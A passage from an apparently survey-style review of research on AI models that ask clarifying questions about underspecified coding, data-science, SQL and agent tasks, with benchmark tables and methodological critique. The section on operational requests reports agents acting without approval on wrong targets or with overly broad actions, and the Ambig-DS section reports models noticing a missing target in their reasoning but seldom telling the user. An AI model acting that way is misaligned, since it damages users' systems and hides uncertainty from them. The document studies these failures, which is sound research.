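They first read annotators' notes on 112 highly underspecified reports and sorted the gaps into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the bug, and software versions. They then removed different categories of information from complete reports and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions without asking questions. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the full reports.

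To share out the effect among the categories, they used Shapley values, which come from game theory. The value of category i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other categories, n is the number of categories, and v(S) is the predicted success when the report contains the categories in S. This is the average gain from adding category i, over every order in which one could add the categories. As an invented example with two categories, suppose that success is 20% with neither, 40% with error information only, 24% with expected behaviour only, and 46% with both. Error information adds 20 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, so its value is 21. Expected behaviour adds 4 or 6, so its value is 5.

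In the real data, error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), while expected behaviour had 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a tendency. The values are averages of absolute size, so a category that made the agent do worse would rank as high as one that helped by the same amount.

According to the paper, the information people omit most often is not the information that matters most, but the paper's figures conflict on this point. In the text, 65% of the reports lack expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, while the table of categories reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most frequent omission is also the most damaging.

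CLARITI is a version of Qwen3 8B, a model from 2025. It first imitated 3,000 examples made from real software reports, then trained with GRPO on 1,000 more. A judge model scored each set of questions in four stages:

- Non-redundancy, the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- Diversity, the share that aren't generic or near-copies of each other.
- Answerability, the share whose answers appear in the full report. "Share the stack trace" would usually pass, whereas a question about the order in which internal components run would usually fail.
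- Relevance, the average weight of the categories that the questions address. Error information has a weight of 0.340 and expected behaviour 0.105.

A set of questions that fails a stage earns nothing from that stage or any later one. Otherwise, the reward is the unweighted average of the four scores. Each score is an average over the questions asked, so adding a weak question lowers the reward, and no score rewards coverage. This probably explains why CLARITI asks so few questions.

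The researchers tested it on 250 shortened reports from projects outside its training data. GPT-5 played the user, and a separate agent with a fixed model wrote the code.

| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 Nano, prompted | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
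| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, full report given | 41.6% | 0 | |

Out of 250 bugs, CLARITI fixed three more than GPT-5, a negligible difference, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It closed three quarters of the gap in bugs fixed between the shortened and the full reports.

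Success collapsed in the ablation without the answerability stage, and something other than answerability must account for part of the collapse. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig conclude from it that unanswerable questions actively harm the coding agent by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than the ablated version's and led to more fixes, while the imitation-only version had more answerable questions than the finished model and hardly helped.

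### Coding assistants that learn from whole conversations

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work with a simulated collaborator who has the finished code. In their programming tasks, the model receives a short description of a Python function and has up to ten exchanges to find out the conditions and edge cases. Ten hidden tests then determine whether it succeeded. A second set of tasks involves designing web pages.

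The difficulty is working out which of the ten exchanges deserved the credit. Zhou and colleagues train a second model, the critic, which sees the finished code that the assistant can't see. The critic scores a turn of L words by

A = (1/L) Σ log [ π_critic(w_l | conversation, finished code) / π_ref(w_l | conversation, finished code) ]

where π_ref is the critic before training. It learns from pairs of complete conversations about the same task, by raising the total score of the more successful one relative to the other. The program then samples 16 possible responses for each turn, has the critic rank them, and trains the assistant with DPO to prefer responses from the top half. Nobody has to label requests as ambiguous or list what they leave out.

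Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, solved 6.9% of the programming tasks in one turn and 22.4% when it could talk with a collaborator but had no further training. Training it to imitate successful conversations raised this to 28.2%, and training it with SWEET-RL raised it to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. SWEET-RL reached only 31.2% when its critic was trained without access to the finished code. The test tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks, and every request was incomplete. Some of the gain could have come from better coding.

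Two smaller projects trained models to ask clarifying questions. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned code model asked questions on 63.6% of the problems in a benchmark of incomplete programming tasks. The model's rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double that of the baseline models. Darji and Lutellier combined a small classifier that detects unclear requests with a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that writes the questions. For the unfinished JavaScript function, their system asked which data to return and what to do on failure, while the original model only explained the code. Student programmers rated the system's questions more precise than the original model's in 68% of comparisons. But GPT-4o-mini generated both the training requests and the initial test requests from the same template, so the test shows little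 about how the system would handle other people's requests.

### Was training on software necessary?

Large models apparently don't need training on software tasks to clarify coding requests, as long as something makes them ask. GPT-5 matched CLARITI's success with only a prompt, and the 2026 models in SWE-Clar recovered much of the missing information when instructed to clarify. Training on software let CLARITI reach the same success with a smaller model and fewer questions.

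Imitating software examples was not enough either. After training on 3,000 of them, CLARITI fixed barely more bugs than an agent that received no answers. The gains came during training with rewards, and the relevance weights are the only part of the rewards specific to software. Without them, CLARITI fixed 12 fewer bugs, a drop of 4.8 points, which is little more than one standard error if the two results are independent.

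Nobody gave these reports to a model trained to ask in another subject, such as Zhao and colleagues' model for mathematics and medicine, so we can't tell whether that training carries over to bug reports. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also don't report how the original Qwen3 8B does with a prompt. Zhao and colleagues' model did learn to ask about subjects it hadn't practised, which makes some carry-over plausible. But it might struggle, as CLARITI does, when noticing what's missing requires a close understanding of the code. Because all 250 reports were incomplete, the CLARITI results can't show whether software training helps a model decide when to ask.

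### Instructions that could damage the wrong system

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study requests to operate software, such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Their benchmark, UNDERSPECBENCH, has 69 task families, each modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same while the wording varies along three axes. Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one. Target certainty also has four, from a unique name to a phrase that could refer to several objects. Blast radius has two, a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. This gives 32 versions per family and 2,208 prompts in total. A program checks what the agent changed. If the agent did nothing, a language model classifies its final message.

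The five configurations combine three models with three agent programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini date from late 2025, and DeepSeek-v4 dates from 2026. In all five configurations, the agents acted without human approval.

| Agent program and model | Asks | Refuses | Stops without asking | Acts correctly, within scope | Acts on a wrong target | Wrong target or too broad an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
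| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 32.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 46.3% |

The 55.8% to 67.8% of runs that crossed a boundary in the paper's abstract counts only runs in which the agent acted. Among all runs, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%, as shown in the last column.

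An unclear target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the instruction named the object uniquely, compared with 75.1% when it was vaguest. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not nearly enough to offset the rise in errors. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, so the possible damage barely affected whether they went ahead. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, while a dangerous setting doesn't point to any missing fact. A model that learned its threshold for asking from trivia or tax tables, where every mistake is about equally harmful, would not learn to ask more readily when mistakes could do more damage.

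The comparison between agent programs is directly relevant to transfer because the model stays the same. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. The additional questions didn't make the model safer, since it acted on a wrong target slightly more often in Codex. Its rate of correct actions was also almost ten points lower there, so many of the questions seem to have replaced actions that would have been right.

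## Data analysis and database queries

Coding requests usually become ambiguous because somebody left a requirement out. A question about a database can be a complete, ordinary sentence and still have two answers, because the tables contain two things that fit one of its words. Suppose a manager asks "What was our revenue in March?" and the company keeps this table of orders (invented):

| order | month | billed | received |
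|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | March | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | March | 200 | 150 |
| 4 | April | 90 | 90 |

A model that answers such questions writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Two queries fit the manager's sentence:

- `SELECT SUM(billed) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March'` returns 400.
- `SELECT SUM(received) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March'` returns 270.

Both queries run without an error. The manager sees only one number and has no reason to suspect another. To notice the ambiguity, the model has to read the schema (the list of tables and columns) and realise that two columns could be "revenue". The two queries would return the same number if every customer had paid in full, so whether the model needs to ask depends on the rows as well as the columns.

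CIGAsk's tax table is a small example of the same problem, but Li and colleagues didn't test those weights on database queries. The evidence in this section comes from general-purpose models and from a model trained on databases.

### Choosing a target or a metric without asking

In a typical data-science task, an agent gets a dataset and builds a model that predicts one of its columns. It needs to know which column to predict (the target) and which formula scores the predictions (the metric). In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took complete tasks and removed one of these two details.

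The researchers hid which column was the target in 51 tasks. In one original task, the target was the number of bicycles rented each hour, in a column called "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same numbers in a different order, and changed the prompt to ask for a "value". They then added noise until a simple model could predict both columns about equally well, though a noticeable difference remained on seven tasks. They tried to identify the real target with three statistical methods and three language-model prompts. These were right 49% to 63% of the time, and none was significantly better than chance. Real tables seldom give so little context, and the ambiguity is probably easier to notice with two unexplained columns called "val_1" and "val_2" than with "billed" and "received".

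For another 61 tasks, they deleted the metric from the prompt but left the data unchanged. In one, the agent has to decide whether an aerial photograph shows a cactus. The original metric measures how well the agent ranks the photographs by probability. The edited prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", so an agent may submit yes-or-no labels and lose much of the score.

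Five models worked on the tasks in OpenCode. When the target was ambiguous and they could not ask, they built a model for the wrong target on 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of tasks. Choosing at random between two candidate columns would be wrong about half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong more often than that, perhaps because an agent can also invent a third target. On the bicycle task, for example, Gemini 3 Flash concluded that the two columns were casual and registered riders, and predicted their sum.

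GPT-5.4's average score on these tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is a baseline and 1 is the best known result. One question to a truthful simulated user brought it back to 0.52. Across the five models, the question recovered between 60% and 89% of the loss. A missing metric cost less, between 0.04 and 0.09, and one question recovered at least three quarters of that. (These shares come from rounded scores.)

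That recovery relied on an open prompt, under which agents asked about nearly everything. This prompt let the agent ask one question or decline. A strict prompt added that the agent should ask only if it couldn't solve the task otherwise, and that needless questions carried a penalty. The table gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Missing target, open prompt | Missing target, strict prompt | Missing metric, open prompt | Missing metric, strict prompt |
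|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, 51% | 94%, 0% | 100%, 33% | 70%, 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98%, 88% | 96%, 2% | 95%, 95% | 16%, 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 67%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 5%, 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100%, 98% | 51%, 8% | 79%, 87% | 0%, 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94%, 65% | 33%, 4% | 100%, 87% | 0%, 0% |

For missing targets, the strict prompt raised GPT-5.4's threshold for asking but barely changed its ability to tell tasks that needed a question from those that didn't, with d' about 1.2 before and 1.3 after. Gemini 3 Flash's d' rose from about 0.9 to 3.8, so it could tell them apart very well, and the open prompt had led it to ask anyway. Most of its needless questions asked for things outside the scope of the exchange, such as modelling advice.

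Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably detect when to ask, and that no prompt they tried makes up for this. Their results support this conclusion for missing metrics in four of the five models. But it understates the ability of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a balanced accuracy of 97% for targets and 85% for metrics under the strict prompt.

The researchers also had a language model read the agents' reasoning from the runs in which the agents couldn't ask questions. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the missing target in 64% of these runs, GPT-5.4 in 30% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. So some models noticed the problem, but they hardly ever told the user about it. Only GPT-5.4 ever told the user that its choice of target was open to correction, in 4% of its final answers.

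No model explicitly mentioned the missing metric. A missing metric doesn't make the data look odd, and an agent can fall back on familiar defaults such as accuracy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never mentioned the metric in its reasoning when it couldn't ask, asked about it on 70% of tasks once the strict prompt made it consider the matter. A model's failure to mention a gap in its reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it can't notice the gap.

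The paper seems to overcount silent failures. It puts them at 16% to 62% of the runs without a metric, but that includes runs in which the agent submitted a copied baseline or a constant. For four of the five models, the share of such submissions barely changed when the agent could ask questions (it was 33% both times for Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the missing metric was probably not their main cause.

### Training a model to ask about databases

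In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions before another model writes the query. They first had to deal with "oracle leakage", in which simulated users reveal too much.

A simulated user can count a point as clarified even though no question raised it. To measure this, the researchers ran a script that only repeated "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." In one set of requests, the script got credit for 74% of the missing points when Gemma-3-27B played the user and 8% when Qwen3-14B did. In another check, the asking model saw a request about a different database from the one the user had in mind. On one set, Gemma still credited it with 71% of the missing points.

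A simulated user can also reveal more than a question warrants. When the user could read the correct query, a script that asked for the exact SQL raised the rate of correct queries by up to 10 percentage points. A model that trains with such a user may learn to ask questions that no manager could answer.

The researchers therefore simulated the user during training with a program that compares the words of a question with a stored list of ambiguous terms and returns a stored reply. Qwen3-8B asks the questions, and Qwen3-Coder-30B writes the SQL. Only Qwen3-8B is trained, so any improvement in the queries has to come from the questions.

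The reward, called question-F1, ignores the SQL altogether. Let p be the share of the model's questions that settle something new, and r the share of missing points that it settles. Then

question-F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If a request has two missing points, a model that asks about both and stops earns 1. If it asks only one useful question, p is 1 and r is 0.5, so it earns 0.67. If it asks four questions and two are useful, p is 0.5 and r is 1, so it also earns 0.67. On a complete request, the model earns 1 for staying silent and 0 for asking. As with AskBench's rubric, someone has to list every missing point in advance, but here each wasted question lowers the reward in proportion.

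The training set contained 537 requests adapted from BIRD, a collection of questions about real databases, and 41 of them were complete. The researchers tested the trained model on six sets of requests without changing its weights. Two of the sets come from BIRD, and the training included nothing from the other four.

| Test set | What is missing | Missing points settled, before and after training | Correct SQL, before and after |
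|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | A reworded request has several readings | 67.7%, 83.4% | 59.5%, 71.9% |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | Notes that explain terms in the database | 69.8%, 79.3% | 69.0%, 72.2% |
| BIRD-Interact (new) | About three unclear points per request | 57.7%, 65.1% | 9.7%, 9.7% |
| AMBROSIA (new) | The sentence has two readings | 71.7%, 81.8% | 35.0%, 37.3% |
| AmbiQT (new) | Two columns fit the same word | 58.3%, 65.0% | 56.3%, 59.4% |
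| TACO (new) | The request doesn't name the table or a value | 85.1%, 89.8% | 72.8%, 77.0% |

The gain in points settled transfers zero-shot to all four new sets, but it averages 7 points there, compared with nearly 13 on the two BIRD sets. The change in task is small compared with those in earlier sections, because the model still asks about SQL requests and only the databases and the kind of gap are new. The results come from a single trained model.

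Prompting alone gets quite close. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the untrained model three different prompts. The simplest told it to ask about unclear parts of the request. The other two told it to list every term that might be ambiguous, with earlier questions shown either as a chat or as a ledger of settled and open points. The trained model used the ledger. These are averages over the four new sets, calculated from their results:

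| Model and prompt | Missing points settled | Questions that settled something new | Correct SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 61% | 61% | 43% |
| Untrained, checklist as chat | 68% | 52% | 44% |
| Untrained, checklist with ledger | 68% | 26% | 43% |
| Trained, checklist with ledger | 75% | 29% | 46% |

The trained model settles more unclear points than the untrained model does with any prompt, but about seven in ten of its questions are wasted. It would probably score lower on the measure it was trained on than the untrained model with the simple prompt.

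The trained model also seems never to have learned to stop asking. Each AMBROSIA and AmbiQT request has exactly one missing point, and the model may ask at most three questions. If it always asks all three, the share of useful questions will equal the share of missing points settled divided by three. The reported figures match this on both datasets, with 81.8% of points settled and 27.3% of questions useful on AMBROSIA, and 65.0% and 21.7% on AmbiQT. So the trained model must have asked all three questions on practically every request, as the untrained one did with the same prompt, though it did learn to include the right question among them.

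The tests don't show whether the model would ask needless questions about complete requests, because its prompt states that the request contains at least one ambiguous term, and complete requests skip the questioning stage. The results show how the model chooses a question, but they don't test whether it notices that a request is incomplete or decides to ask.

The choice of reward also seems to matter. Two models rewarded for correct final SQL resolved about 71% of missing points across the six sets, compared with 77% with the question-F1 reward and 68% without training. In another run with the SQL reward, on BIRD-Interact, correct queries were so rare that few groups of attempts contained both a success and a failure, and the model's questions got worse during training.

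### From ambiguous sentences to ambiguous schemas

AMBROSIA (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) and AmbiQT (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2023) contain different kinds of ambiguity. In AMBROSIA, the wording of the request is ambiguous. For example, the price in "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" may apply to both or only to the programs. AmbiQT's requests are clearly worded, but the database has redundant parts, such as two columns with synonymous names or a stored total next to the figures it sums. A method that handles ambiguous wording might fail when the ambiguity comes from the database.

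Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *Probing Ambiguity* with a system called AIR. One agent proposes the most likely reading of the request, and a second agent must find a different one. The system turns each reading into SQL, runs both queries, and discards a reading if its result duplicates another's. For the wellness request, the queries return two and six rows, so AIR shows the user both readings with their results and asks which one they meant. CONTRA applies much the same test to programs.

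AIR prompts existing models with five worked examples from AMBROSIA instead of training its own. The researchers used it on AmbiQT without adapting it. Their experiment therefore tests whether the method carries over, not whether a trained model does.

Yin and colleagues compared AIR with IntentRL, a model that Saparina and Lapata had trained by reinforcement learning on the ambiguous sentences in AMBROSIA. IntentRL writes five queries for each request and doesn't ask the user anything. Yin and colleagues report that AIR had the higher F1 score for finding the valid queries on AmbiQT, where the schemas are ambiguous. They did not include the model from which IntentRL started, so the comparison can't show whether training on ambiguous sentences helped or hurt with ambiguous schemas.

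On AMBROSIA, the trained model, IntentRL, scored higher than AIR when both systems could read the whole database (0.786 against 0.729). When they could read only the schema, IntentRL's score fell by about a fifth and AIR scored higher (0.679 against 0.618), though AIR had some help because it still ran its queries on the full data.

The asking model trained on BIRD requests is better evidence on the same point. It improved over its own untrained version on both AMBROSIA and AmbiQT, though by less on AmbiQT, where the gap is in the schema.

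### Good questions and wrong queries

On BIRD-Interact, the same model resolved 7 points more of the missing information, but the share of correct queries didn't change. A developer who looked only at query correctness would conclude that the training had failed to transfer.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also ran a script that asks about every listed gap and gets every answer, which separates failures caused by missing information from failures to write the query. On BIRD-Interact, the SQL model got 7.9% of requests right with no questions, 9.7% with the untrained model's questions, and 10.1% with the script's. Complete clarification adds about two points, so nearly all the failures on this benchmark are failures to write the query. The SQL model is from 2025, and good questions could help more with a stronger one.

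By contrast, the same comparison on the AmbiTab-Bird requests gives 26.3%, 66.7% and 86.2%, so questions help a great deal and better ones would help further. But this set includes only ambiguous requests that a smaller model got wrong without clarification and right with it, which guarantees a large effect. AMBROSIA and AmbiQT were not filtered this way. With every ambiguity resolved, the SQL was right on 42.1% of AMBROSIA requests and 73.7% of AmbiQT requests. Training closed about a third of the gap between accuracy with the untrained model's questions and these ceilings on AMBROSIA, and less than a fifth on AmbiQT.

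## Long tasks carried out by agents

When a model works through a task over dozens of actions, a clarifying question is more disruptive than in a chat, because the user may have turned to other work and the agent must either wait for a reply or guess. The agent may also discover an ambiguity only partway through the task. For example, an agent told to use "the latest dataset" may not learn that there are two candidates until it opens the folder. An agent running unattended also needs a way to ask, since it may produce only tool calls until it finishes. Developers therefore often add a tool called ask_user, which sends the user a question and returns the reply.

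None of the experiments below tested a model trained to ask clarifying questions in question answering on long agent tasks, and CLEAT's gains on tool tasks came from training on tasks of the same kind. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models. It shows how much the same model's tendency to ask changes with the task, the instructions or the surrounding software. A model trained to ask would face these changes too.

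### Removing information in measured amounts

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made underspecified tasks from complete ones in three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, whose tasks require several online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software. They kept only tasks that models could do at least partly with complete instructions, so that missing information would be the likely cause of later failures.

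A language model first marks the removable pieces of each task and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context. It rates each piece for criticality (how badly the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value) and for guessability (how easily the agent could work out the value), each on a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a required output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.

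The researchers then remove one or two pieces and have agents attempt the shortened task three times. They call the gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed and the end results differ, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed. In one of the 285 finished variants, the agent gets an attendance file, a list of salary rates and the column names for a payroll table, but no instruction to calculate earnings.

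Deleting a detail can also leave a task that is complete in itself. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", which gives no reason to ask a clarifying question. A judge model filters out such tasks, and it removed 18 of the 233 office candidates.

Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often on MCP-Atlas when more information was missing, but asking made up for the difference. Without the ask_user tool, it succeeded on 60.5% of tasks with one piece missing and 38.7% with two. With the tool, those rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%.

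Agents had more trouble when a detail was made vague than when it was deleted. In one office task, the instruction is to make the table headers sky blue, and it gives the exact colour code. Deleting the colour leaves an instruction to change the background colour, which is visibly incomplete. The vague version says to use "a specific shade of blue". Across the office candidates, vague wording produced 173 outcome-critical gaps and deletion produced 146. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong guesses. Much of the training described in earlier sections relied on deleted facts, so a model trained that way might overlook gaps left by vague wording.

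### Invited and uninvited agents

The finished variants were all made by deleting information from the tasks. In the system prompt, Pu and colleagues tell the agent that an automatic grader will look for exact answers and that "This task may be missing critical information", and they point it to the ask_user tool. GPT-4.1 plays the user, with access to the complete task, and is supposed to reveal only what the researchers removed.

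The table shows how often each model asked at least one question, then its success rate without and with the tool. Success means at least one of three attempts passed. All five models date from late 2025.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | asks 97%; 42% → 74% | asks 87%; 34% → 40% | asks 81%; 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | asks 73%; 47% → 78% | asks 48%; 32% → 39% | |
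| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | asks 73%; 39% → 71% | asks 79%; 29% → 35% | asks 11%; 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | asks 63%; 46% → 72% | asks 18%; 32% → 37% | asks 12%; 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | asks 50%; 44% → 65% | asks 32%; 32% → 36% | asks 0%; 73% → 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked clarifying questions in 79% of office runs but only 11% of code repairs, although the weights and the warning were the same. Fewer of the code variants had outcome-critical gaps (31%, against 47% for office work), but that difference is too small to explain the drop. On the outcome-critical code variants, the tool for asking questions raised the model's success rate only from 45% to 48%. The agent software changed along with the task, so either the software or the task could have caused the drop.

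GPT-5.2's 22-point gain on code probably overstates the value of its questions. Without the tool, it passed none of the outcome-critical code variants and all of the others, while the other models passed 26% to 45% of the outcome-critical ones. This suggests that variants were classified as outcome-critical based on GPT-5.2's own three attempts. A model that fails three times partly through bad luck will do better on a rerun even if it asks nothing.

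*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ask when nobody prompts them to. It ran 300 sessions on seven TheAgentCompany tasks with the ask_user tool switched on, apparently without the warning. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. With the warning, the rates on that benchmark were 87%, 79% and 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so the gaps are only approximate, but all three models asked more often with the warning and ranked in the same order.

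A model may fail to ask because it can't recognise a gap or because it was never invited to ask. Sonnet asked nothing in most of the office sessions without an invitation, but it asked in most runs with one, so its silence seems to come largely from the missing invitation. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing on code repair, even though it had the tool and the warning and used both on other kinds of task. It may not notice what a bug report lacks, or it may follow a fixed repair routine that leaves no room for questions, as Qwen 3 Coder seemed to on Ambig-SWE.

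One added line about the user also changes how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user, 300 runs for each:

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in average task score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
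| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The task score gives credit for partial progress. Making the user more available led the agent to ask 80 more questions but raised its score by only 2.3 points, while making the user busy led it to ask 62 fewer and lowered its score by 6.6 points. The extra questions evidently helped much less than the ones the agent dropped would have.

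Inviting a model to ask can also lead to needless questions. Pu and colleagues report ask rates only for tasks with something removed, so the benign variants are the closest to clear requests. GPT-5.2, working as usual on the office tasks, asked in 74% of runs with an outcome-critical gap and 58% of runs with a benign one. When it had to write a plan first, the rates were 77% and 88%. If the benign rate is treated as the false-alarm rate, d' falls from about 0.4 to −0.4. Planning seems to have raised more doubts without helping the model choose which ones to ask about, though there are only 15 benign office variants.

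GPT-5.2 also tended to ask several questions in one message, which a judge model counted as a fault because users find it harder to answer them all. AskBench's reward favours such messages, so the judge would probably fault a model trained with it here too.

### The same model in different agent software

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that assembles what the model reads and carries out its tool calls. Ji and colleagues found that one model asked three times as often in one harness as in another, but they compared only a single pair of harnesses. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested each of five models in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). The models, all from 2026, are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

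The researchers adapted 48 tasks from two existing collections and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six underspecified. In each underspecified version, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks the agent to pick "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal only names the file. Every combination ran three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

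A run succeeds if the agent finishes the intended task and breaks none of its original constraints, including any that the researchers removed from the request. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request.

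| What the request lacks | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

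When goals were missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs, and 95.2% of those runs failed. The same combinations succeeded 80.3% of the time on the complete versions of the tasks. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated gain of about 24 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. It also doesn't count any rule the agent broke before asking.

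Across the six underspecified versions, agents asked questions in an average of about 14% of runs, far less often than most of the models in LHAW. The example requests that Huang and colleagues print don't invite the agent to ask. Still, agents could sometimes recognise that information was missing without such an invitation. With GLM-5.3 in Codex, the agent left the task unfinished, asked a question and broke no rules in 55 of 141 runs with a missing goal, compared with one of 141 runs on the complete versions. In another 57 of the missing-goal runs, it also stopped without breaking a rule but asked nothing, so an unfinished task is a poor sign that the agent was seeking more information.

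The zero for missing constraints shouldn't count as a failure to notice. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version with the constraint missing instead encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. That is a complete request for a different task, the kind LHAW's filter is meant to remove, and agents finished it about as often as the original (77.5% against 77.0%). They had little reason to ask whether an unmentioned rule existed.

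The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The standard deviation of the average ask rates was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models, though NullClaw accounts for most of the variation across harnesses. Huang and colleagues ran Codex in its non-interactive mode, which may have lowered its ask rate.

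Because questions went unanswered, the benchmark penalises a harness that encourages them. NullClaw's average success was 2.3 points below Codex's, but 6.4 points above it in the estimate that credits answers. The best harness also depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the larger DeepSeek model's success on underspecified tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Success on complete tasks was also a poor guide to success on underspecified ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best on complete tasks and worst on underspecified ones.

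A model trained to ask may therefore have a different hit rate in another harness, even if the tasks are identical. A developer who measured transfer in only one harness could mistake an effect of the harness, good or bad, for an effect of the training.

### When the answer arrives

A question can be well chosen and still come too late. An agent that spends 30 actions building a report by calendar quarter has wasted most of them if the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati and colleagues formalise this with the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, which they call commitment, C(t). The value V of an answer at time t then has an upper limit:

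V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If half of an agent's actions so far depended on a wrong guess about the goal, the answer to a clarifying question is worth at most half of what it would have been worth at the start. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its work. Gulati and colleagues expected goals to affect every later action and inputs to affect only the steps that use the data, so answers about goals should lose their value faster than answers about inputs.

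To test this, they took 84 of the LHAW variants, switched off the ask_user tool, and inserted the missing information at a fixed point as a user message, along the lines of "By the way, I should have mentioned". The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model had needed with complete instructions, so its timing did not depend on the model's own judgement about when to ask. Three of the models come from LHAW, and DeepSeek V3.2 was added for MCP-Atlas. The table gives the share of cases with at least one success in three attempts, where a case is one variant attempted by one model.

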